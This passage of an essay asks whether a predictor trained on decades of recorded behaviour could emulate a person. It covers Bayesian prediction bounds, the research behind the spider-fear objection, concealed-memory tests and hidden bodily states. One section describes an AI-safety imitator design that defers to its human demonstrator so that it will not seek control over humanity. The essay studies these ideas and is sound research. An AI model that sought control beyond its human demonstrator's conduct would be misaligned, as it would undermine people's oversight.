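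The proof starts from the sum that defines ξ, which includes the term *w*μ(*a*₁:ₙ) and has no negative terms. So ξ(*a*₁:ₙ) is at least *w*μ(*a*₁:ₙ), and the ratio of μ to ξ is at most 1/*w*. The logarithm of that ratio is therefore at most ln(1/*w*). The ratio for the whole life is the product of the ratios at each moment, so its logarithm is the sum of the excess penalties at each moment.

The average excess at any moment cannot be negative, since no rule predicts the person better on average than the true one. If the total stays finite over an endless series of moments, the average excess must shrink towards zero. With 100 equally weighted hypotheses, *w* is 0.01 and the limit on the total is 4.6. If the person always drinks coffee, the predictor would reach that limit by giving coffee a probability of 0.1 on just two mornings.

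Hypotheses about people usually involve matters of degree, such as how impatient someone is, and a finite list can't cover every degree. Hutter shows that for a typical family of hypotheses with *d* adjustable quantities, the limit grows with the number of moments in the record, *n*, but only in proportion to (*d*/2) ln *n*. With 1,000 such quantities and the 420 million moments of the earlier example, the growing part is about 9,900, which is tiny when spread over 20 years.

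### Twenty years in bits

Applying the limit to a person requires a value for *w*. If it takes *K* bits to pick out the right hypothesis, there are 2ᴷ candidates. If they all have equal weight, *w* is 1/2ᴷ and the limit is *K* × ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the same conversion for a source that has no randomness, where *K* is the length of the source's shortest description.

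We can also measure the record in bits. Zheng and Meister got their figure of 10 bits a second by asking how many different things a person could have done in a given time. A fast typist copying a manuscript makes 10 keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second. The record holder for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded took in 65 bits while studying it for 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. Other activities in their survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to more than 40 for some measurements of reading. At 10 bits a second, 20 years of 16-hour days would contain about 4.2 billion bits of behaviour.

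That is four times Landauer's estimate of learned memory. The table shows what the limit allows if describing the person takes a billion bits, and what it allows if a population prior cuts the description to ten million. The second figure is illustrative and assumes that a model of people in general could supply 99% of Landauer's billion bits.

| Description of the person | Limit on total excess penalty | Average per waking second over 20 years | The same in bits |
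|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion bits | 693 million | 1.65 | 2.4 |
| 10 million bits | 6.9 million | 0.016 | 0.024 |

The ideal predictor's mistakes could add up to as much information as 4.8 years of behaviour contains if it has a billion bits to learn, but no more than 17 waking days' worth if it has ten million.

*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) shows that after a predictor has seen some data, its future error is at most ln(1/*w*′), where *w*′ is the weight it now gives the true hypothesis. Data about other people can therefore help. Footage of a thousand strangers can reduce the weight of hypotheses that fit no human being, which leaves more weight for those that might fit the person being modelled.

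Both rows of the table give upper limits, not forecasts, and the predictor may do much better. But nobody can lower the limit by much without further assumptions. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves this with an example in which every possible string of *n* binary digits is equally likely. Past digits are no help in predicting the next one, so the predictor goes on making mistakes until all *n* have appeared. The same would happen with a person made up of a billion unrelated facts, each of which showed only once. The limit also doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen. If someone has a first child in year 18, the predictor may make many of its mistakes that year, after a long run of success.

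A record would probably reveal less than 4.2 billion bits about the person. When the typist copies a manuscript, anyone who has the manuscript can predict nearly every keystroke while knowing nothing about her except that she types accurately. Her 10 bits a second are mostly information about the text. Zheng and Meister also say that people need the full rate only in the most demanding situations, and few people live at that pace for 16 hours a day.

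In another respect the figure is too low, because it counts only differences that matter to the task and ignores yawns and how hard the typist strikes the keys. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) similarly notes that a blink between two keystrokes does not change the text. But a copy's makers might learn something from a blink, or from a pause before someone answers a question about their marriage. In *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Case Western Reserve University reported that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. It is unclear whether the way someone walks reveals much about what they believe.

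If only a tenth of the 4.2 billion bits concerned the person and the rest reflected their surroundings, 420 million bits would be about the person. That is less than half of what it would take to pin down a billion-bit description, but 42 times what it would take to pin down a ten-million-bit one. The case for behavioural emulation therefore depends more on how good the population prior is than on whether the cameras run for 10 years or 20. Nobody has measured how many bits separate one person from a good model of people in general.

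### Conditions on the guarantee

Cohen and Hutter are interested in imitation because of AI safety. They argue that an advanced imitator should imitate humans well, and so should not gain total control over humanity, since no human ever has. Convergence results make it possible to prove that an imitator is good. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that keeps weighted hypotheses about a demonstrator and acts only to the extent that the most heavily weighted ones agree.

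This imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis assigns 0.8 to coffee and 0.2 to tea, and another assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator chooses coffee with probability 0.5 and tea with probability 0.2, and asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability of 0.3. Cohen and colleagues prove that these requests become rarer over time, and that an event sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge.

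In their toy example, a travel agent picks restaurant features for three fussy clients who leave if the choices stop suiting them. The imitator begins with about half a million hypotheses about her intuitions. Over 20 runs of a simulation in which the clients needed roughly 12,300 recommendations, it asked her for help an average of 487 times, and no client left. But she was always available to help, whereas a copy made to outlive someone would have to act on its own when its hypotheses disagreed.

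The experimenters also put the true hypothesis on the list. The only assumption Cohen and colleagues make about the demonstrator is that the list contains the true hypothesis, and the limit of ln(1/*w*) depends on this too. If the person's true rule is missing, *w* is zero and there is no limit. One remedy is to include every computer program that could choose actions, giving shorter programs more weight. The list then contains anyone whose behaviour some program could produce, and many people would accept that this includes human beings. But no computer could work through such a list. Engineers can train a neural network, but they have no proof that any setting of its weights matches a particular person.

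The mathematics also assumes ideal inference, in which the predictor considers every hypothesis and updates all their probabilities after each action. Ordinary training instead makes small adjustments to a single set of weights. *Just Imitate Humans?* suggests a simpler scheme, picking the most probable hypothesis once there is enough data and then keeping it fixed, but acknowledges that this also assumes unlimited computation and that real systems would have to approximate it. Experiments are needed to determine how close actual models come to ideal inference.

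The true rule, μ, gives the probability of each action given the recorded history, so it doesn't fully describe a mind. Anything the record leaves out, such as how the person slept, appears only as uncertainty in those probabilities. Hutter writes that the aim is to predict the next symbol well, not to identify the true source. If two hypotheses give the same probabilities throughout a person's life, their relative weight never changes, even if one describes someone who would panic at the sight of a spider and the other does not. When its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees that an ideal predictor will come to predict the person well on the kinds of history that the person's life produces.

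## Would the copy fear spiders if the record contains none?

Even an ideal predictor can learn about a person only what that person's life reveals. The spider objection, raised by a LessWrong commenter, starts from this limit. The commenter added that humans are hardwired to fear spiders, but that claim is weaker than the objection's logic.

### Why the odds stay where they started

Suppose a woman called Anna has never come across a spider, even in a picture or a story. On one hypothesis, *F*, she would panic at the sight of one. On the other, *C*, she would stay calm. The two hypotheses agree about everything else. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after *N* moments of her life:

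$$\frac{P(F\mid \text{record})}{P(C\mid \text{record})}=\frac{P(F)}{P(C)}\times\prod_{k=1}^{N}\frac{F(a_k\mid h_k)}{C(a_k\mid h_k)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before anyone looks at the record. The product after it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable Anna's actions were under the two hypotheses. Since no history *h*ₖ contains a spider, each of her actions is equally probable under *F* and *C*, so all 420 million factors are 1 and their product is 1. Odds of two to three at the start are therefore still two to three after 20 years, and sharper video or a longer record without spiders would not change them.

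Ordinary training has the same limitation. In the breakfast example, each morning's coffee or tea pushed the weight up or down. Now imagine a weight that affects only the copy's reaction to spiders. If the record contains no spiders, the slope of the penalty with respect to this weight is zero at every step, so the weight keeps its initial value. Real networks use the same weights for many purposes, so training on other events would shift the copy's reaction to spiders as a side effect, but nothing would push that reaction towards Anna's.

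This is consistent with the limit on a predictor's total error, because a wrong guess about one spider adds almost nothing to the total. For example, if the copy gave panic a probability of 0.4 and Anna panicked, the penalty would be 0.92.

The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only if the disposition has never affected anything Anna does. Most people who fear spiders know it, and they may shake out their shoes, turn down a camping trip or ask someone else to fetch the ladder from the shed. Each of these actions is more probable under *F* than under *C*, so a record can contain evidence of the fear even if it contains no spiders.

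Real records would also contain plenty of spiders. In *Understanding animal fears*, people rated various animals, and spiders were the most familiar of the four most feared, with an average familiarity of 4.76 compared with 2.73 for snakes. Snakes were also more feared than spiders, so a snake would have been a better example for the commenter. But the argument applies to any situation a person might never face during the recording, such as a shipwreck, a serious bribe or the birth of a first child.

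### What "hardwired" could mean

A child might be born with a fixed fear of spiders, which would appear at first sight without any learning. Or the child might have only a bias in attention, which makes spiders easier to notice and harder to look away from. The child might also be born ready to learn the fear, and so come to fear spiders more easily than mushrooms after an equally bad experience.

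The commenter's claim requires a fixed fear, which would make Anna afraid of the first spider she saw. If she instead had a bias in attention, she would notice the spider quickly and perhaps stare. If she had a readiness to learn, she might be calm until a friend screamed, and then fear spiders for years.

Nearly all adults have heard that spiders are nasty, so psychologists have turned to babies to decide between these possibilities. Rakison and Derringer reported in 2008 that five-month-olds look longer at a simple drawing of a spider than at versions with the parts partly or completely scrambled. Scrambling a drawing of a flower made no such difference. This suggests that babies are born with a rough template of a spider's shape, or acquire one very early. But people look longer at things they like as well as things they fear, so looking times can't show that the babies were afraid.

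Other experiments found similar effects for snakes. *Superior detection of threat-relevant stimuli in infancy* (LoBue and DeLoache, 2010) found that babies aged 8 to 14 months responded faster to snakes than to flowers, and faster to angry faces than to happy ones. *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain* (2020) used scalp electrodes to record brain activity while babies aged 7 to 10 months watched flickering pictures of animals. Snakes produced a stronger response than frogs or caterpillars, especially at the back of the head, where the brain processes vision. The caterpillars are a useful comparison because they are also long and thin. The researchers interpreted the stronger response as increased attention.

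### Pupils and toddlers

The experiment that comes closest to measuring an emotional reaction to spiders in babies recorded the size of their pupils. Pupils widen in dim light, but also with arousal, which releases noradrenaline, a chemical involved in the body's stress response. Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, showed 16 six-month-olds in Uppsala, Sweden, eight photographs of spiders and eight of flowers, matched for colour, size and brightness, for five seconds each. The babies sat on their parents' laps, and the parents wore blacked-out glasses so that they could not react to the pictures. The babies' pupils widened by an average of 0.14 mm for spiders and 0.03 mm for flowers.

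The same babies also saw snakes and fish, and their pupils widened by an average of 0.16 mm for both. The researchers suspected that the excitement of seeing a snake might have carried over to the next fish. They then showed only snakes to 16 more babies and only fish to another 16. The average widening was 0.29 mm for snakes and 0.17 mm for fish.

The snake result is fairly persuasive, though it rests on two groups of 16. The spider result is weaker because a spider is an animal and a flower isn't. Fish, which nobody thinks babies are born to fear, widened the babies' pupils at least as much as spiders did. Hoehl and colleagues caution that the results for fish and spiders are only roughly comparable, because brightness differed between the two pairs of pictures, but they accept that babies may simply find animals exciting. Pupil widening also doesn't distinguish fear from other kinds of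 arousal. Hoehl and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which seven-month-olds' pupils widened more for happy faces than for fearful ones.

Denzer (2018), in a commentary also titled *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, criticised the researchers for assuming that spiders and snakes threatened early primates and that wider pupils indicate fear or something unpleasant. He complained that they offered no zoological or fossil evidence for the first assumption.

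If babies were born with a fixed fear of snakes or spiders, toddlers should have it too. But Hoehl and colleagues report little evidence that children between 18 months and three years fear live snakes or spiders or avoid them spontaneously. The children might already have got used to spiders through harmless encounters, but few city children have met many snakes by 18 months. Hoehl and colleagues favour a readiness to learn the fear over a full inborn fear.

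*Fear in Infancy* (LoBue and Adolph, 2019) goes further, reviewing how babies and young children respond to snakes, spiders, heights and strangers and presenting evidence against psychologists' traditional view that these are the objects of our earliest fears. Part of the dispute is about what counts as fear. According to Child and Family Blog's *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution*, LoBue and Adolph count a response as fear only if it includes a negative emotional reaction and at least one other response, such as avoidance or a faster heartbeat, and they expect the response to grow as the threat grows. The experiments on looking times, brain activity and pupils don't meet this standard, because none established that the babies felt anything negative.

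The blog's headline overstates the role of parents. *From words to worries* (2026), a study of how parents and young children in different cultures talk about animals, found no significant correlation between parents' and children's fear of spiders or snakes. However, parents who used more negative language about an animal tended to have children who did the same. If talk helps to create these fears, a record with sound could contain the cause of someone's fear of spiders even if it never showed a spider, provided the recording began in childhood.

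### Monkeys that had never seen a snake

Psychologists have raised monkeys in laboratories to find out what they fear, which nobody can do with children. *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) describes work with 22 laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that had never encountered a snake. To test for fear, Cook and Mineka put an object in an open box and a treat on the ledge behind it, so the monkey had to reach over the object for the food. A frightened monkey hesitates or refuses to reach, and may also grimace, clutch the cage or look away.

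At first, the monkeys reached over toy snakes about as quickly as over wooden blocks. Over the next three or four weeks, each monkey watched videotapes, in 12 sessions, of other monkeys that were terrified of snakes. The experimenters had edited the tapes so that one group saw these monkeys apparently recoiling from toy snakes, while the other group saw exactly the same behaviour apparently in response to silk flowers. Afterwards, the first group feared toy snakes, but the second group still reached over the flowers without hesitation.

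A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, replaced the snakes and flowers with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Monkeys that saw others panic at the crocodile came to fear it, but those that saw the same panic at the rabbit did not come to fear the rabbit. In related work, Cook and Mineka had used the same videotaped flowers as a signal for a food reward, and monkeys learned the signal roughly as quickly with flowers as with snakes. Their failure to learn to fear flowers therefore can't have been because they ignored them.

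Adult monkeys that have never encountered a snake are about as close as an experiment can come to the person in the spider objection, and these monkeys were not afraid. But they learned to fear snakes much more quickly than flowers, and since they had no experience of either, the difference was probably inborn. This may not extend to people and spiders, since the monkeys saw toys, and a live, moving animal might have frightened them without any training. Still, the Association for Psychological Science's *People Aren't Born Afraid of Spiders and Snakes*, which reports on a review of research with babies and toddlers, similarly concludes that humans aren't born with these fears but can learn them very quickly.

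On this evidence, Anna would probably notice her first spider quickly, but she might well not be afraid of it. The commenter's example was therefore badly chosen, but the formal argument doesn't depend on it. Let *F* be the hypothesis that Anna would learn to fear spiders after watching one friend panic, and *C* the hypothesis that she wouldn't. Both hypotheses predict the same record until a friend panics in front of her, because an unused readiness to learn, like an unused fear, leaves no trace in behaviour.

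### How genes could make anyone afraid of spiders

It is not obvious how genes could produce a fear of spiders. The AI researcher Alex Turner explains the difficulty in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), with the example of death. Adults have a learned concept of death. Before they learn it, nothing determines which neurons will hold it, so genes can't specify a connection from those neurons to the ones that produce fear. Turner compares this to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't say which parts of the network will represent trees, and so can't write a program that reads the concept from them.

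Turner argues that a concept does not have to form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. The brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so their concept of a person probably sits somewhere else. If caring about others depended on a circuit that detected this concept only in its usual place, people born blind would not care about others. Turner put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3%.

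Genes can connect a detector to signals from the eye, because the nerve cells that carry those signals are in a predictable place. Turner gives the example of a detector for cute faces. By the same reasoning, genes could build a detector for a small dark body with legs sticking out in all directions, but not one for the thought that there might be a spider in the attic.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives a more detailed account in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026. He divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its output starts out random and becomes useful only through experience. The steering system consists mainly of the brainstem and hypothalamus, and its reactions come from the genes.

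Byrnes's best example is how a mouse escapes birds. A dark blob expanding overhead is often a bird diving towards the mouse. Apparently, a circuit in the mouse's brainstem detects such blobs and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. The cortex couldn't do this job, because it might never learn the pattern, and if it did, the pattern would have no predetermined location that genes could wire to the running circuit. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes vision twice, once in the cortex and once in a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus.

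The steering system also trains the learning system by sending it signals such as rewards. Suppose a crude detector responds to a leggy shape on the wall and triggers a burst of arousal. The cortex can learn what tends to come before the burst, such as cobwebs, a dark cellar or the word "spider". Eventually a person might shudder at the mention of a tarantula, though no gene contains the concept of one. Byrnes lists fear of spiders and fear of snakes among inborn drives. His theory explains how such fears could be inborn, but it isn't evidence that they are.

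The detector could draw attention to spiders without producing fear. A comment on Turner's post describes a theory that fits the experiments on babies and monkeys better: the senses are biased towards shapes that resemble spiders and snakes, but the part of the brain that learns fears treats these shapes like anything else. Because people pay more attention to the shapes, they are more likely to connect them with anything frightening that happens at the time. People could therefore learn these fears readily without a special mechanism for doing so. But the theory does not easily explain why monkeys learned equally fast about snakes and flowers when the lesson was about food.

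*The heritability of human values* uses twin studies to criticise Turner's argument. These studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. The paper argues that if people's values differ partly because their genes differ, then genes must affect values somehow. That is true, but genes could do so without wiring up concepts. A gene that made the spider detector slightly more sensitive, or that made a child learn every kind of fear a little faster, would also make identical twins more alike in their fear of spiders.

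For the same reason, twin studies of animal fears can't settle whether the fears are inborn. They measure how far genes explain the differences between people. If everyone were born with the same fear, there would be no differences to explain, and the measured genetic contribution would be zero. Twin studies are more relevant to the problem of telling one person from another, which the makers of a copy would also face.

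### What other people's reactions reveal

Anna's record contains no spiders, but other people's records do. A model trained on recordings from the thousand volunteers with cameras would learn how often people scream at a spider, how often they catch it with a glass and a piece of card, and what else the people who scream have in common. The copy of Anna could draw on these patterns when it first encountered a spider.

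This is the main reply to the spider objection, and it is strongest if the commenter is right about hardwiring. If every person were born with the same fear, a model of people in general would include it, and the copy would be afraid even if Anna's record contained no spiders. The copy could also acquire a shared bias in attention entirely from data about other people. In *Moving spiders do not boost visual search in spider fear* (2024), for example, spiders distracted adults from a visual search task, and they distracted people who fear spiders no more than people who don't.

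The inborn machinery may also be fairly simple. In a reply to *The heritability of human values*, one commenter guessed that describing the brain's inborn reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. After all, a human has about 25,000 genes and about 100 trillion connections between neurons. If that guess is roughly right, the inborn part that all people share is small, and a large collection of other people's records would be more than enough to learn it from.

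However, not everyone fears spiders. In surveys that Hoehl and colleagues cite, more than a third of children and of adults report a strong dislike of spiders and snakes, while between 1 and 5% have a clinical fear. Suppose 40% of people fear spiders. Without any other information, the copy should give Anna a 40% chance of being one of them, or odds of two to three.

Her record might still contain indirect clues to a fear of spiders. *What's the Risk?*, a study of fearful people's expectations, found that people with a strong fear of spiders gave higher estimates of risk on every scale of a questionnaire about bad outcomes. Their average scores were at least 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) above those of people with little fear of spiders. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a difference of 0.7 means that someone in the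 fearful group is about twice as likely as someone in the other group to score above the fearful group's average, since half of the fearful group do and only about a quarter of the other group do.

Suppose the copy can tell from Anna's conduct that she is a worrier of this kind. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times 2=\frac{4}{3},\qquad P(F)=\frac{4}{4+3}\approx 0.57.$$

The clue makes panic the more likely outcome, but the copy's prediction is about as uncertain as before. It had assigned a 60% probability to Anna being calm, and now assigns 57% to her panicking. The improvement over many people is also modest. If half of those who fear spiders are worriers, and a quarter of the rest are, then predicting panic for every worrier and calm for everyone else would be right 65% of the time, compared with 60% for predicting calm for everyone.

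Several clues are stronger evidence than one. The table shows how the probability of a nearly universal, common or rare disposition changes as clues are added, assuming the clues are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 2.

| Share of people with the disposition | After one clue | After five independent clues |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5% | 99.97% |
| 40% | 57% | 96% |
| 3% | 6% | 50% |

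The middle row gives supporters of behavioural emulation some reason for hope. Twenty years of video would contain far more than five facts about Anna, and a model might find connections that no psychologist has thought of. But independent clues are hard to find. Someone who worries about flying probably also worries about burglars, illness and deep water, and these are largely the same clue. If a fear depends on an accident of childhood, such as whether an older brother once put a spider in the bed, there may be no further clues. The bottom row is also discouraging, because much of what makes a person unusual is rare by definition.

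A predictor can report that Anna has a 57% chance of panicking at a spider, but a copy that meets one has to either panic or not. If it always takes the likelier course, it has a 57% chance of matching Anna. If it chooses at random according to the probabilities, as models that generate behaviour often do, that chance falls to 51%. Its first reaction then becomes part of its own history. Since people who have panicked at one spider usually panic at the next, the copy will tend to keep reacting the same way. It could spend years with a consistent, human attitude to spiders that differs from Anna's.

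### Showing the person a spider

A simpler way to find out is to show Anna a spider on two different days and record what she does. These two short tests would reveal more about this disposition than 20 years of ordinary life without spiders. Suppose that nine in ten people who fear spiders recoil from one in a jar, and that one in ten other people do. If Anna recoils the first time, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the copy's estimate of the probability that she fears spiders rises from 40% to 86%. If she recoils again, and the two reactions are independent given whether she fears spiders, the estimate rises to 98%.

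The test doesn't need a live spider. In the 2024 search experiment, pictures and animations of spiders produced clearly different levels of anxiety and disgust in people who fear spiders and people who don't, but distracted both groups equally. Anyone who measured only how long the spiders held people's attention would have wrongly concluded that the groups were alike. The makers of a copy would have to record the responses that reveal fear, and a camera on Anna's shirt would miss her expression.

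Testing would be most useful where people differ a lot and the difference matters. There's little point in checking whether Anna pulls her hand away from a flame. A model of people in general could help choose the tests by picking out situations where its predictions of what she would do are uncertain. The imitator Cohen and colleagues designed does something similar, and would ask Anna what to do at the moment a spider appeared.

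Anna couldn't be tested on everything. If she took ten-minute tests for 16 hours a day, she would get through about 700,000 in 20 years, a tiny fraction of the situations she might face. The tests would therefore be useful only if her reaction in one situation helped predict her reactions in others, which it doesn't always. *Attentional, emotional, and behavioral response toward spiders, scorpions, crabs, and snakes* (2023) found no evidence that fear generalises between spiders and scorpions, although they are related and look somewhat alike. Anna's reaction to a spider in a jar may also be a poor guide to how she would react to one on her pillow.

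Some tests would change the person. Psychologists treat phobias by exposing people to the thing they fear, so showing Anna many harmless spiders might cure the fear the tests were meant to detect. In Cook and Mineka's second experiment, monkeys that had watched others panic at a toy rabbit were less disturbed by the rabbit afterwards than at first. Tests can also create a fear, as the snake videotapes did. In either case, the copy would learn about Anna as she was after the tests changed her.

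Other tests would be unethical. Cook and Mineka note that experimenters cannot ethically give human subjects fears as intense as real phobias. Experimenters also can't stage a shipwreck to find out whether Anna would give up her place in the lifeboat, or falsely tell her that her child has died. Actors and virtual reality could reproduce some of these situations, but Anna might behave better than she would in a real one if she knew or suspected it was a test. This leaves open whether a brain scan could reveal such a reaction before anything had triggered it.

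The spider objection therefore fails for the dispositions it was meant to cover, because the copy can learn from data about other people any reaction, or readiness to acquire one, that evolution has given all humans. The objection does hold for dispositions that vary between people and have never been expressed. The copy can only estimate how likely these are, and its estimates may be good on average without being right about Anna. If she had a thousand such dispositions, and each of the copy's best guesses had a 65% chance of being right, it would get about 350 wrong, and nobody could tell from her record which ones.

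## What about memories and bodily states that the record does not show?

Anna's record contained no evidence of how she would react to a spider, because nothing had ever triggered the reaction. It would also leave out hidden states that are with her every day. She may remember an event she has never mentioned, and she acts on hunger, pain and tiredness that a camera does not pick up. A copy without the memory would lack one of Anna's beliefs about her own past, while a copy that can't detect hunger might know exactly how often she eats and still be unable to tell whether she will eat now.

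### When a memory leaves no trace

Suppose that as a child Anna hid her grandmother's ring in one of eight places, four in the house and four in the garden, and never told anyone. If all eight are equally likely, it takes three yes-or-no answers to find the ring, so an outsider's uncertainty is three bits. The mutual information between Anna's memory and her behaviour is the average amount by which watching her reduces this uncertainty. If she would refuse to let anyone dig up the garden when the ring is there, and allow it otherwise, watching her rules out four of the eight places. The mutual information is then one bit, and two bits of uncertainty remain.

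In symbols, with *M* for the memory and *B* for all the behaviour in the record,

$$I(M;B)=H(M)-H(M\mid B)=\sum_{m,b}p(m,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(b\mid m)}{p(b)}.$$

*H*(*M*) is the uncertainty about the memory before anyone observes the behaviour, and *H*(*M* | *B*) is the average uncertainty afterwards. On the right, *p*(*m*, *b*) is the probability that the memory is *m* and the behaviour is *b*. The fraction is the ratio of the probability of *b* for someone with memory *m* to the probability of *b* when the memory is unknown.

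If Anna would do exactly the same things wherever the ring was, the two probabilities are equal for every memory and every behaviour. Each fraction is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the sum is 0. Better training can't change this, because the copy is connected to the memory only through the record, and processing data never adds information about where the data came from. Twenty years of video might contain hundreds of millions of bits about Anna, but none of them concern the ring. Records of other people could show where children usually hide things, but not where Anna hid the ring.

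The LessWrong commenter was right about a memory that has no effect on behaviour. However, the record also contains what Anna saw and heard, so if the camera had been running when she hid the ring, it would have filmed where she put it. The objection therefore applies mainly to events before the recording began and to thoughts she never expressed.

Very small effects on behaviour can also add up to strong evidence. Suppose that when someone mentions jewellery, a person with a hidden ring pauses before answering 60% of the time, and anyone else pauses 50% of the time. A single pause is very weak evidence. But if Anna pauses in 120 of 200 such conversations, the odds that she has a hidden ring rise by a factor of 1.2¹²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰, or about 56. This calculation assumes that nothing else explains the pauses, such as a family quarrel over an inheritance, and the pauses give no clue to where the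 ring is.

### Sweat, gaze and hesitation

Psychologists have studied how far memories show in this way, mostly to help the police. In the concealed information test, an examiner asks a suspect multiple-choice questions, such as whether the murder weapon was a knife, a rope or a hammer. An innocent person should react to all the answers alike, while someone who knows the right one tends to react more strongly to it. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, describes an early experiment by David Lykken, who measured how much people sweated. He detected 88% of those who had committed a mock crime and wrongly accused none of the others. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a review of many experiments in which the tests identified, on average, 83% of people with the knowledge and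 wrongly flagged 4% of people without it.

The test did worse in real investigations. In two studies of Israeli police cases, it wrongly flagged 2% and 5% of innocent suspects but missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. Ben-Shakhar suggests that poor use of the test may explain some of the misses, because the police asked, on average, no more than two questions, right after a different kind of lie-detector test.

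A memory of a staged theft is also unlike an old private memory. *Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories Using a P300-Based Concealed-Information Test* (Meixner and Rosenfeld, 2014) came closer by testing memories that people had formed without trying, during their own everyday activities. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a larger brain response to words connected with those activities. The test correctly separated all 12 people who saw such words from the 12 who saw only unrelated ones.

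Video doesn't record sweat or brain waves, though, and what it does record is less revealing. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* reports that facial expressions and body movements reveal lies with around 50 to 55% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. Response times are more promising, since people respond more slowly to an item they recognise, according to *No evidence for the utility of negative cues*. A camera pointed at the eyes could also record where someone looks.

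In *Looking to Deceive*, Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues (2026) tested what gaze reveals with 75 students in Belgrade. One group stole an envelope from a professor's office and then had to hide the theft. A second group read an article with all the details of the theft and had no reason to hide what they knew. A third knew only that a theft had happened. Everyone then read unfinished sentences about the theft and looked at sets of four pictures. Some sets included the right answer. The students who had read the article looked longer at the right answers, and a program could distinguish them from the uninformed students with up to 92% accuracy. But the thieves had learned to control their gaze without any instruction. The best program identified only 56% of them, and it misclassified 24% of the uninformed students as thieves.

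This difference matters for the copy. If Anna has never mentioned the ring only because nobody asked, her eyes may reveal that she knows about it, as with the informed readers. She is more like the thieves if she is keeping the ring secret.

Other experiments suggest that some memories are hard to hide. *Eye see through you! Eye tracking unmasks concealed face recognition despite countermeasures* reports that people's gaze rested longer on familiar faces even when they tried to hide that they knew them. In *Detecting concealed familiarity using eye movements*, how well familiarity could be detected depended on the task. The researchers measured how often a trial with a familiar face would score higher than one without, where guessing gives 50%. In a simple task the figure was 81%, but it fell to 57% when people used tricks to avoid detection. When people had to memorise the faces, it was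 96% despite the tricks, perhaps because memorising left them less attention for the tricks.

Whether recognition can be detected also depends on the kind of memory. *Eye spy a liar* found reliable signs of recognition for the faces of people the viewers knew personally, but not for faces they had only just learned. Even a parent's face doesn't always produce a detectable reaction. In *Subtle Gaze and Pupil Dynamics*, Chen, Mathôt and Akyürek (2026) showed students a rapid stream of strangers' faces that sometimes included their mother's or father's. Changes in pupil size revealed recognition in 55% of students in one experiment and 33% in another, and eye movements added little.

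In all these experiments, somebody chose the pictures or questions to provoke a reaction. In ordinary life, nobody shows Anna photographs of eight hiding places side by side. Memories may often affect behaviour, but a record of daily life would capture most of these effects only by chance, mixed with everything else that makes a person pause or look away.

### Knowing that something happened but not what

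A concealed information test can confirm a detail only if the examiner has already thought of it. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues point out in *It's a match!?* that the test also doesn't establish where the knowledge came from. Anna might recognise a picture of the ring because she hid it, or because her mother described it to her. Some details leave stronger traces than others. In *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, Gamer and Berti (2012) tested 20 people a week after a mock crime and found that their skin reacted more to central details than to peripheral ones.

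In a variant called the searching test, the examiner tries to find out something they don't know. Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, told half of their participants where on a road from Kabul to Islamabad a fictitious group planned to plant a bomb. The participants then watched a dot move along the road on a map while sensors recorded their breathing and sweat. If investigators searched the quarter of the road around the point where an informed participant sweated most, they would find the bomb about 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

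That is a real effect, but a small one in terms of mutual information. Learning which quarter of the road holds the bomb is worth two bits. Raising the chance for one quarter from 25% to 45% is worth

$$0.45\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.25}+0.55\log_2\frac{0.55}{0.75}\approx 0.14\text{ bits}.$$

The experimenters also knew there was a bomb on this road. The makers of a copy would not know in advance which memories to look for. They could test for a long list of possible memories, but at a false-alarm rate of 4%, testing for 1,000 events that never happened to Anna would give the copy about 40 false memories.

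Asking her would be much easier. Someone who wants a copy of herself has a good reason to write down what she has never told anyone, and a few evenings of writing would recover more than years of tracking her eye movements. She would still leave out secrets she was unwilling to reveal and memories that come back only with the right cue, such as the smell of a particular shed.

Such a gap could be very hard to detect in a copy's behaviour. If Anna changes the subject whenever someone asks about her grandmother's ring, the copy will learn to do the same, even though it has no memory of where she hid it. The difference might appear only if Anna would one day have told someone, and the copy made up a hiding place instead.

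### Hunger as a hidden input

Bodily states pose a different problem because they affect behaviour strongly and often. Suppose a colleague offers Anna a biscuit every afternoon, and she takes one only when she is hungry. She is hungry on half of the afternoons, but the record doesn't show which.

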